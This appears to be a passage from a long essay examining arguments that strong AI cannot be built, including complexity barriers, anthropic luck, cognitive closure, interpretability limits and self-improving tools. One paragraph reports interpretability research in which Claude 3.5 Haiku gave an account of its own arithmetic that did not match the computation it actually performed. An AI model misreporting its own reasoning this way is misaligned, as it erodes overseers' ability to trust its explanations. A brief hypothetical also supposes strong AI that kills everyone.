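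They suspect that the world must somehow be "friendly" to minds, and perhaps to evolution, in that it tends to present solvable problems. This is very close to Guerzhoy's point about structured data. But if the world was friendly enough for evolution to solve a problem that is NP-hard in general, engineers may benefit too, because their machines learn about the same world and can also learn from the behaviour of minds that evolution has already produced. To defend the barrier, van Rooij and colleagues would need to explain why this friendliness helped evolution but will not help engineers.

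### P = NP, or a lucky planet

In his classification of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy derives a dilemma from the existence of brains. If people are wholly physical, if a physical process produced them, and if producing beings with human-level language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely event.

If P equals NP, the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think that searching for a program is intractable. A computer can quickly check whether a short, fast program fits a set of examples, so there would also be a fast method for finding one. That method might still be too slow in practice, because "fast" only means that the time grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, and the power could be large.

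Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P and NP differ than believe in such an unlikely event. This doubt is unusual but respectable. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P and NP differ, but a minority of informed people disagreed or weren't sure.

The choice is less stark than that, because evolution only had to solve problems of the size it met on Earth, and it had a vast amount of time and material. In 2023 Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated that 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. Evolution could have found minds without any special luck, through a search too large for engineers to carry out.

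But this works only if evolution didn't search blindly through all possible programs. If every one of 10⁴⁰ cells had tested a different program, they could have covered all the programs of about 133 bits, while the human genome contains about 6 billion bits. Evolution succeeded because partial solutions were useful, so it could keep small improvements and build on them. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal before it has an eye, and a few neurons help before it has a brain. On Earth, at least, there seems to have been a path to minds with useful steps along the way.

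A search that imitated the evolution of intelligence in full is still out of reach for now. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum page, cites an estimate from Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that matching the computing power of that evolution would take more than another century of Moore's law. Moore's law is the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, so a century of it would multiply that number by about 10¹⁵. But engineers don't have to repeat the parts of evolution unrelated to intelligence, such as how bacteria came to digest sugar.

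### What a lucky planet would look like

Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a flaw in the argument that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to too. However unlikely intelligence is to evolve, anyone who asks how likely it is will be on a planet where it did. Because of this selection effect, people can't learn how common intelligence is from the fact that it arose on Earth, any more than a researcher can learn what fraction of people survive a shipwreck by interviewing only the survivors.

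Minds might evolve on every suitable planet (the "easy" hypothesis) or on only one in ten billion (the "hard" hypothesis). Suppose the universe has 10²⁰ suitable planets and every planet with minds has the same number of observers. Then minds evolve on all 10²⁰ planets if the easy hypothesis is true and on about 10¹⁰ if the hard one is. In both cases, every observer finds that minds evolved on their own planet.

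What observers should infer depends on how they should reason about their own existence. Philosophers have two main rules for this:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist.
- Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight.

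If someone starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely, the evidence leaves the odds even under the self-sampling assumption, because a random observer is certain to see that minds evolved on their planet whichever hypothesis is true. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds become ten billion to one in favour of the easy hypothesis, because it implies ten billion times as many observers.

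The size of the universe also matters. If there were only 1,000 suitable planets, the chance that minds evolved anywhere would be about one in ten million under the hard hypothesis. The existence of any observers would then be strong evidence that minds evolve easily, even under the self-sampling assumption.

| Suitable planets | Odds for "easy", self-sampling | Odds for "easy", self-indication |
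|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | Even | Ten billion to one |
| 1,000 | Ten million to one | Ten billion to one |

Someone who believes in a lucky Earth therefore needs a universe with very many chances for that luck, and a reason to reject the self-indication assumption. Astronomers have found enough planets to make such a large universe plausible. One reason to reject the assumption is that if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, it makes you certain that you live in one. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, replied that this is a warning against careless use of infinity, not a fault in the assumption. The self-sampling assumption is also difficult to apply, because the answer can depend on which beings count as observers. The calculation can't settle whether Earth was lucky, because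 its result changes from even odds to ten billion to one depending on a disputed rule.

Even if evolution did need luck to produce minds, the improbable event might have been the origin of life, or of cells complex enough to form animals. Either could make minds extremely rare without making their programs hard to find, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps. The luck would be a barrier to strong AI only if it came in the development of intelligence itself.

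### Octopuses and crows

Other intelligent animals offer evidence about this, and some of it is unaffected by the selection effect. Observers must have had intelligent ancestors, but they could exist without octopuses that open jars or crows that make tools. The ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago. If intelligence had depended on an extremely unlikely accident after that, we wouldn't expect it to have arisen in both lines.

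In slides for a talk, Shulman argues that octopus, crow and elephant intelligence must have been fairly easy to evolve from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. He offers three interpretations. The first is that human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve from there. The second is that the step from a clever animal to a human is extremely unlikely. The third is that the ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend into a good brain, and we see such a nervous system only because planets without one have no observers.

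Even if the ancestor had an unusually good nervous system by luck, engineers wouldn't need the same luck, because living animals have inherited that system and neuroscientists can study it. Copying it could be easier than discovering it, and artificial neural networks already borrow a few of its features.

The extremely unlikely last step would be a more serious obstacle, but the timing is some evidence against it. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out what a history with such steps should look like. If an event would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable, then on the few planets where it happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in that period. If several such "hard steps" have to happen in order, they divide the period into roughly equal parts on average, including one after the last step. Earth may remain suitable for complex life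 for about another billion years, out of roughly 5.5 billion in all, which would fit four or five hard steps.

In this model, hard steps take hundreds of millions of years on average, even on lucky planets. Animals about as clever as apes have probably existed for only a few tens of millions of years. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the probability that a given step took less than 30 million years is about 3%. So if the model is right and the guess about when such animals appeared is roughly correct, the step from clever animals to humans was probably not hard.

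Daniel Mills and colleagues disputed this model in *Science Advances* in 2025, arguing that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that complex life evolved without extraordinary luck once the environment was ready, for example once the air held enough oxygen. An innovation may also look unique when it wasn't, because the first group to make it kept others out, or because other groups that made it died out. They offer this as an alternative for scientists to test, and haven't shown that every step was easy. If they are right, the slow arrival of humans reflects Earth's chemistry and gives little reason to think that intelligence is hard to find.

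### Failures that leave survivors

Selection effects might also distort the evidence from AI projects. Suppose strong AI is fairly easy to build but always kills everyone soon afterwards. Then anyone looking back over the history of AI will find only failures, and a long enough run of them would look like evidence that strong AI is impossible. A civilisation might even see promising projects collapse through a series of absurd accidents, because nobody would be left wherever a project had succeeded.

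This idea isn't a barrier to strong AI. It assumes that strong AI is possible, and it does nothing to stop the next project, just as surviving many rounds of Russian roulette gives no protection in the next one. There is also little for it to explain so far, since the history of AI is less than a century long and its failures have ordinary causes, such as slow hardware and a lack of data.

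## The limits of human understanding

People might also fail to build strong AI because they aren't clever enough. The first section mentioned an argument of this kind from the thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, which runs in full:

1. Building strong AI requires sufficiently advanced tools.
2. Making those tools requires a sufficiently advanced understanding.
3. The human brain has "hardware limitations" that keep it from reaching that understanding.
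4. Computers don't have those limitations, but people need the understanding before they can program computers to serve as the tools.

People therefore couldn't build strong AI without outside help. The argument needs no new physics because it limits the builders, not the machine, so a strong AI delivered by aliens would still work. It also allows for brains and computers, since brains evolved without anyone having to understand them, and people understand computers well enough to build them.

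The second step depends on the unstated premise that people can't build what they don't understand. So the argument fails if people can gain that understanding or can build strong AI without it.

### Cognitive closure

In the 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn described a limit of the kind the third step needs. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist. Human minds are biological products too, so McGinn thinks it would be surprising if they could grasp everything. He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which systematically elude them. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the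 philosopher Jerry Fodor summarizes McGinn's view as saying that we either aren't smart enough or are "smart in the wrong way".

McGinn applies the idea to consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people can't find that property by looking inward or by studying the brain. Looking inward reveals experiences, but not how they depend on neurons. Studying the brain reveals things with a size and a position, and scientists can explain those without mentioning experience. He also argues that if we had a theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, we would understand what that experience is like. We can't understand that, so it seems we can't understand the theory either.

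Even if this is right, it matters mainly for strong AI in Searle's sense. An engineer who wants a machine to do a chemist's work doesn't have to know why chemists are conscious. Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of human behaviour may be a mystery to humans would, if true, be a bigger problem. McGinn mentions it, but he thinks the mystery of consciousness is on a different level, and his arguments don't support Chomsky's suggestion.

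Such predictions also have a poor record. In the seventeenth century John Locke thought that a true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, argues that cognitive closure fits badly with intellectual history and takes no account of the sciences whose limits it is supposed to set. He also reports that McGinn acknowledges the thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument.

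McGinn later argued that people understand things by breaking them into parts and seeing how the parts combine according to laws, and that consciousness doesn't fit this pattern. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply that he conflates failing to find an answer intelligible with being unable to state it. Nobody can comfortably picture a particle in two places at once, for example, but physicists wrote down quantum mechanics and engineers use it to design lasers. If the theory of intelligence turned out to be equally strange, engineers could still use it.

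In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could understand. He compares them to general-purpose computers, which can run any program if they have enough time and memory. In his view, a person who can create explanations at all can create any explanation, using paper and computers to make up for a slow brain and a bad memory. This is a good answer to the claim that some ideas will always be beyond human understanding. But Deutsch has no good answer to the claim that finding an explanation will take too long, because being able to understand every explanation doesn't guarantee finding a particular one within a thousand years.

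According to a saying often attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Nobody has proved this, and the obvious way to prove it fails because a system can contain a complete description of itself. Programmers have written short programs that print their own full text. Understanding also takes much less than a complete description. An engineer can understand a chip with billions of transistors because the same few arrangements occur over and over. We would have to study the brain to find out whether it is repetitive in the same way.

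### Explaining a mind from its behaviour

People in the thread disagreed about how hard it would be to work out how a brain works. One called reverse engineering an almost perfect metaphor for solving an NP problem. Another, who had compared NP problems to finding a needle in a haystack, replied that reverse engineering is more like being given a needle-finding machine, with loops of copper wire and a plug, and having to build another. Computer scientists have since proved several results about how hard reverse engineering is.

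In *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), Rich, de Haan and colleagues, three of whom later worked on the Ingenia theorem, imagine a scientist called Dr. Conjectura. Her position is much like Ingenia's, except that she wants to explain a mind instead of building one. She has an error-free list of situations and what the mind did in each. She must find a description of the mind that is consistent with the list and no longer than some limit, so that it would fit in a journal article or a book. The description can say what the mind does or give the steps by which it does it.

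| Limit on length? | Can a computer always find an explanation? | Can it find one quickly? | Can it check one quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, as in the definition of the complexity class P. Rich and colleagues prove that the task stays hard if the explanation has to fit only half the data, and even if the mind has few internal states and follows simple rules. Conjectura could still recognise a good explanation if she came across one by luck.

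These are worst-case results. A task counts as tractable in the paper only if a single method is fast for every possible list, and the negative answers hold only for some of the languages in which Conjectura might write her explanations. The language matters because, in an ordinary programming language with no length limit, she could copy out her data as a table, which would fit the data perfectly but explain nothing. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem applies here too, because the proofs don't use any fact about human behaviour. They rule out a general recipe for explaining minds, which is what Rich and colleagues mainly warn against, but Darwin and Einstein worked without a general recipe too.

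### Finding the parts that matter

Conjectura sees only behaviour, but explaining behaviour can be hard even with full access to the inside of a system. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, consider a researcher who has a complete map of a neural network and can record from or interfere with any part of it. They prove that it is still hard to find a circuit that is enough to produce a given behaviour, and that even a good approximation is hard to find.

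*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves similar results for artificial networks, in which researchers really do have full access. A circuit here is a set of neurons together with the connections between them. The task is to find a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, either for one input or for all of them. One of the proofs uses a well-known NP-hard puzzle, which asks whether a crowd includes k people who all know one another:

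1. Take any crowd and build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more.
2. Set the strengths of the connections so that a circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons can do the whole network's job if, and only if, k people all know one another. For four people, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons.
3. Anyone with a fast way of finding small circuits could then solve the puzzle quickly, whatever the crowd. Unless P equals NP, nobody can.

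The network in this proof exists only to encode a puzzle about a crowd. Networks trained on text or pictures may or may not be much easier to analyze. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) state in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that their analysis is worst-case, and argue that too little is known about trained networks to assume an easier case. They accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often find circuits that match the network on the test inputs but fail on others.

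The same paper shows that the difficulty depends on what the researcher is looking for. Finding the smallest circuit that does the job is intractable, but it is easy to find some circuit that does the job, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. The researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may include many useless neurons, but it is still informative, and a popular automatic method works roughly this way. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is also easy. Some of the hard tasks are more feasible than they sound, because researchers can translate them into the satisfiability problem, which existing software often handles well in practice.

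### Could the brain be a cipher?

In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) suggest that some of nature's workings may be hidden the way a cipher hides a message. Their example is Huntington's disease. People with the disease have too many repeats of a short stretch of DNA, and those with more repeats tend to die earlier. Doctors can therefore link the genes to the symptoms, but nobody can predict the course of the disease from the neurons that lie between.

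They also imagine an animal with 60 neurons that always moves its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of activity, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. The pattern is different almost every time, and researchers who record thousands of patterns can't find anything the "red" ones have in common.

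A large number of patterns isn't enough to create this barrier, though. Suppose the animal sees red whenever an even number of some particular group of its neurons are on. No neuron tells a researcher anything by itself. But a researcher who suspected a rule of this kind could work out which neurons were in the group from about 60 or 70 recordings, by solving simultaneous equations. (The two-neuron illustration in the paper fails for a simpler reason, since its first neuron is on for red and off for green.)

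Herzog and colleagues give an example of a rule that nobody can learn. It has the form "all of these, or all of these, or all of these", where each "these" is a list of neurons that must be on or off. This example doesn't quite work either, because the proof they rely on applies only to a learner who has to state the rule in that same form, and a textbook they cite explains how to learn such rules quickly by writing them in a different form. They also cite results based on ciphers, which apply whatever form the learner uses. These results assume that certain problems in number theory are hard, and they show only that some rules are unlearnable. Whether the brain uses any of those rules is, as Herzog and colleagues say, an empirical question.

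There is some reason to doubt that neural activity is a code humans can't decipher. Someone who intercepts a coded message doesn't have the key, but an animal's limbs move correctly, so something in its body must decode the pattern of activity. The key is therefore in the wiring. Herzog and colleagues reply that wiring is even more complex than activity, because there are more ways to connect eight neurons than seconds since the Big Bang. But a researcher with a microscope only has to examine the connections that actually exist, though making sense of them could still be difficult.

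### The microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how well neuroscientists' methods explain a system whose workings are already known. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped every connection, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

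The chip should have been far easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It does the same thing every time, and the simulation provides about 1.5 gigabytes of perfect data per second.

In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs that the game happens to need, such as helping to add two numbers. A careless researcher might have concluded that one of these transistors was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

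In another analysis, a program sorted the transistors into types by their connections. The types partly matched real functions, such as storing a value from one step to the next. But none of the methods came close to revealing what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches another.

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscience may be short of good methods as well as data, and that researchers should try their methods on systems they already understand. The study is good evidence that more data alone won't be enough. But people designed the chip, so the study isn't evidence that such systems are beyond human understanding. Jonas and Kording also tested the chip on only three games, all of them complicated. They say that making it repeat a single operation might have told them more, which is much easier to do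 with a chip than with an animal.

Some of biology has turned out to be understandable. One commenter in the thread claimed that evolution is so good at obfuscation that people could copy a brain but never understand it. Another listed things that biologists have worked out, including how muscles contract, how the heart keeps its rhythm and how honeybees communicate, and proposed experimenting on a simulated brain. The microprocessor study suggests that these experiments would need better methods than today's, but there is no obvious reason why people couldn't invent them.

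### Many people

The thread's argument is about the limits of a single brain, but projects of this size involve thousands of people. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner, from the chemistry of the fuel to the software in the cockpit. Each engineer understands one part and knows what to expect from the other parts.

Dividing up the work helps if the understanding is too much for one person to hold in mind, but it helps much less if the problem is a search that doubles in length with each additional item. A million researchers working in parallel can handle only about 20 more items than one researcher can in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Rich and colleagues make the general point that a fixed number of parallel procedures can't solve an intractable problem, and they recommend that scientists try as many different approaches as possible. Dividing up the work also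 wouldn't overcome cognitive closure, if no human being could form the necessary concept. But the limit in the thread's third step is on hardware, and groups, libraries and notebooks are good at getting around limits on memory or attention.

### Building without understanding

People have often made things work before they could explain them. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing it was alive, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain.

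Someone in the thread half-remembered a stranger case, in which a computer had evolved a circuit that depended on transistors that seemed to do nothing. This was probably the work of Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex, published in 1996. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. He used a chip whose connections a computer can change, and worked with a corner of it containing 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined how the cells behaved and connected. The procedure was simple:

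1. Generate 50 random strings.
2. Load each string onto the real chip, play the tones and score how differently the circuit responds to them.
3. Make a new set of 50 by combining and slightly altering the strings, favouring those with high scores.
4. Repeat the scoring and breeding for several thousand generations.

The final circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly, after a search of only about 250,000 of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings. Thompson couldn't at first explain how it worked. It ran without the clock that the chip's designers had provided to keep circuits in step. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit did worse without them. Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much of the explanation.

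The thread's second step is therefore false as a general rule. Thompson had to understand how to score a circuit and how to breed a better one, but he didn't have to understand how the circuit worked. But the circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon, so it worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Telling two tones apart is also very far from strong AI.

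Modern neural networks are a much larger example. Their developers understand the training process well, which makes an enormous number of small changes to the weights, each meant to reduce the network's error. But the result is a list of numbers, often billions long, that nobody chose and nobody can read like a program.

Researchers can explain some of what these numbers do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal features to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that it ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard method of carrying the 1. The tracing method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even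 then captured only part of what the model was doing. That model dates from 2024 and the methods are improving. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. But developers have trained new models without waiting for an explanation of earlier ones.

Copying a system also takes less understanding than designing one. The people who simulated the 6502 needed a map of its connections and an accurate account of how a single transistor behaves, but they didn't need to know what any group of transistors was for. Someone emulating a brain would need a map of its connections and an accurate account of how its neurons behave. The attempts to emulate a worm show that such an account is much harder to get for neurons than for transistors.

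A defender of the thread's argument could adopt a weaker premise, that people must understand some process that leads to strong AI, even if they don't understand the result. That premise seems right, but it would make strong AI impossible only if every such process were beyond human understanding, and people already understand training and artificial evolution well enough to run them. Either process might need far too much computing power or stop improving before it reaches human level. Those barriers would not be limits of human understanding, and a more intelligent builder might face them too.

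The hardware limit remains a more serious objection to designing a mind from first principles, because a designer has to know what each part is for. It might also prevent people from checking a mind they had trained or evolved. Thompson could test his circuit by playing it two tones, but a machine with general ability would face far more situations than anyone could try in advance.

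## Whether people can build tools that exceed them

If nothing can produce something greater than itself, people might be unable to build the brain's equal even if they understood the brain perfectly. A commenter in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* suggested that human brains may be unable to design or build anything more complex than themselves.

The claim that people can't build tools that exceed them doesn't rule out strong AI, which only has to match people. To rule it out, the principle would have to be that makers can only build things less capable than themselves. It would also need a justified exception for evolution, which turned single cells into brains.

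People already build things that beat them at particular tasks. Another commenter pointed out that horses run at tens of miles an hour, while engineers needed only decades to build wheeled vehicles that go hundreds. The commenter added that computers were far better than people at arithmetic almost from the start. Someone replied that the arithmetic comparison is misleading, because a brain does an enormous amount of computing behind each conscious thought. The objection is fair, and being faster at arithmetic isn't the same as having general ability.

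A more careful version of the argument in the thread is that the complexity a mind needs might grow faster than its ability to understand complexity, so a cleverer designer would be even further from understanding its own design. The commenter who proposed this thought it unlikely. The argument also applies only to designers who need to understand what they make, and people can build things they don't understand.

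### Lovelace and Turing

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every machine, the maker's knowledge seems to limit what the machine can achieve.

Turing (1950) thought Lovelace was describing the evidence available to her, not proving a limit on all machines. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that did originate things. He also asked how anyone could be certain their own original work hadn't simply come from what they had been taught.

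Turing disputed the claim that machines never surprise us. He said they surprised him often, usually because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He blamed the claim on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage, took a sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to study its outputs and predict the result for a number they hadn't tried.

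Surprise is poor evidence of ability, since dice are surprising too. Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a better answer to Lovelace. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand a day, sixty people would take fifty years to write it. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it. The teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine. Such a machine still follows its maker's instructions, but those instructions are for learning, and it may learn things the maker doesn't know.

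### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that opposite answers to whether something can build a thing more complicated than itself both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of it plus instructions for assembling it. This suggests that machines can only build simpler machines. But living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and over many generations they have produced far more complicated ones.

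He proposed that both answers are right, depending on how many parts the machine has. A machine with fewer than some minimum number can build only simpler machines, while one with more can build machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He thought the minimum would be in the millions if there were one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

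To show that building need not go downhill, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of parts. It has three components:

- A builds any machine from a description of it, using up the description.
- B copies any description.
- C controls the other two. It has B make two copies of a description, has A build the machine from one of them, then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

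If the description covers A, B and C themselves, the machine reproduces. If it also covers another device, D, a machine without D builds one that has it. The offspring has more parts than its parent and can also reproduce. A random change to the part of the description that covers D produces an altered D, which later generations inherit.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that von Neumann was less interested in self-copying, which even crystals do, than in the minimum complexity needed for evolution.

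The example proves that no law of logic stops a machine from building one with more parts. The threshold is more speculative, since von Neumann said nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it. If there is a threshold, people are presumably above it, because they have children. But the imaginary machine could build D only because it had a description of D, and people who want to build strong AI have to find a description of it first.

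### A limit on descriptions

Algorithmic information theory has a precise result that resembles the maker principle. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. If some program p prints x without any outside input, then:

K(x) ≤ |p| + c

Here |p| is the length of p, and c is a constant that depends on the programming languages involved but not on x. The proof is that p prints x, so the shortest program that prints x can't be longer than p, and c covers the extra length needed to translate between languages. Since x could itself be a program, a program running with no outside input can't write another program whose shortest description is much longer than the first program.

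The output can still be enormous. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, which therefore have a short description.

The bound also doesn't limit ability. The notes *Algorithmic Information Theory* reject Kolmogorov complexity as a useful measure of how complex something is, because it is highest for completely random things. A record of a billion coin tosses can't do anything, but it almost certainly needs a description of about a billion bits, far longer than a good chess program.

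A program that teaches itself a board game shows how far ability can grow within the bound. Arthur Samuel of IBM described one in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). In outline, it worked like this:

1. The program scores a position by adding up features, such as its lead in pieces, each multiplied by a weight.
2. It looks a few moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score, playing against another version of itself.
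3. When looking ahead shows that a position was better or worse than its score, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
4. It repeats this over many games.

Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote the program.

A modern version might replace the formula with a neural network of a million 32-bit weights, which take up 32 million bits. Suppose the learning program is 100,000 bits long, starts from a 64-bit random number and plays a million games, a number that takes 20 bits to write. Anyone with those 100,084 bits could repeat the training exactly and get the same weights, so the finished player has a short description, as the theorem requires. It beats its author because the weights reflect consequences of the rules that the author never worked out. The fallacy Turing described is to assume that anyone who knows the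 rules also knows those consequences.

The bound couldn't rule out strong AI even if people had to work without outside information. A human brain doesn't need a longer description than the whole person does, so at least one thing with human ability is within the limit for a human maker.

### What the maker doesn't have to supply

Makers don't work without outside information. If a program also reads some data d, the bound rises by about the length of d:

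K(x) ≤ |p| + |d| + c

Developers train large language models on trillions of words. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for eighty years would read about four billion. So developers have never seen most of the text that goes into such a model.

Random trials can also supply information that the maker didn't have. Each coin toss adds a bit, and a test can then keep the useful results. Von Neumann's mutations work this way if the environment does the testing. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and many behaviours probably would.

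Turing also saw a limit on how much a pupil can learn from tests. If the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He expected that a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A learning machine therefore needs either a better way to receive information, such as language, or a very large number of trials.

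People still have to choose the data and the test, and a defender of the maker principle could raise this as an objection. But people can choose good data without having read it.

### Tools that make better tools

The thread's argument from human limits also depends on people being unable to make sufficiently advanced tools. But people usually make advanced tools in stages, using simple tools to make better ones.

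A workshop can make something more accurate than its own equipment. In the nineteenth century, the engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a method of making flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. A worker rubs three rough plates together in pairs, turning them along the way, and scrapes away the high spots until every pair fits. Two plates could fit if one bulged and the other had a matching hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if they are flat. If a, b and c are the heights of the plates above flat at matching points, then a = −b because the first two fit, and b = −c because the last two fit, so a = c. The first and third also fit, so a = −c. Both can be true only if all three heights are zero.

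Software has a similar history. A compiler turns code people can read into instructions a chip can run. The earliest programmers had to write compilers in the chip's own instructions, but later programmers could write a new compiler in an ordinary programming language and translate it with an old one. Chip design has changed in a similar way. Engineers hand-drew the layout of the MOS 6502, the 1970s chip that Jonas and Kording studied. Nobody could do that for a chip with billions of transistors, so engineers use design software that runs on earlier chips.

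Compilers also show a limit to how far a tool can improve itself. Suppose a new compiler produces faster code than the old one. If programmers use it to translate its own source code, the compiler itself becomes faster. If they then use this faster version to translate the same source code, they get an identical program, and developers of some compilers use this as a check that everything is working. Repeating the process can't make the compiler any better until someone has a new idea.

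Improvement can continue forever and still have a ceiling. If each generation of a tool is 10% better than the last, the tool is about 117 times as good as the original after fifty improvements. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the tool never gets more than about 21% better than the original. Someone who believes that tools will stop short of strong AI should give a reason to expect the second pattern and a reason to think the ceiling is below human ability.

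A step that tools can't speed up can also limit how much faster the whole job gets. Under Amdahl's law, if tools make a share p of the work s times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If p is 90%, the job can never be more than ten times faster, even with perfect tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's example that even AI that improved itself couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. This kind of limit can delay strong AI but doesn't make it impossible.

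There might instead be a ceiling on intelligence. One commenter argued that it is unlikely to be just above human level, since it could be anywhere on a long scale. It can't be below human level, because people exist, and it is probably far above. The reconstruction of the argument also includes the possibility that the ceiling is close to us for some special reason. Even a ceiling at exactly human level would permit strong AI.

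### A million linked brains

A commenter proposed getting past the limits of a single brain by simulating a million brains on a computer and linking their cortices through a fast connection, so they could work as one team. Anyone who thinks strong AI is impossible would then have to explain why even this team couldn't build it.

A working simulation of even one brain would be strong AI in the sense of ability, so the proposal can't show that people could build strong AI. The commenter also suggested linking living brains with nanotechnology, which avoids this problem but depends on a technology that doesn't exist.

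Others asked why linking would be much better than email. The answer was that simulated brains might run a thousand times faster than ordinary ones, but someone replied that they would then also type their emails a thousand times faster.

The layout of the links matters too. In a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 brains, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, a message between opposite corners has to cross 297 links. A commenter compared this to Chinese whispers. Another suggested arranging the brains in a hierarchy, like a large company. If every brain above the bottom level had ten below it, six levels of links would reach a million brains, and no message would need to cross more than about twelve links.

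Short routes between brains wouldn't make the group a single mind. Memory retrieval and short-term memory depend on particular structures in each brain, and these wouldn't automatically extend across the links. If someone asked the brain at the top to multiply two fifty-digit numbers mentally, there is no obvious reason to think the group could even repeat the numbers. Linking brains might also worsen people's existing biases.

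The objections to linking seem right, but the proposal keeps most of its force without linking. A million simulated researchers, each working a thousand times faster than a person, would do a billion years of research every year. They could each have an ordinary computer and look up one another's work, as people do now. Even that might not be enough for a search that doubles in length with each extra item, since a billion times as much work would allow for only about 30 more items.

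### AI as a research tool

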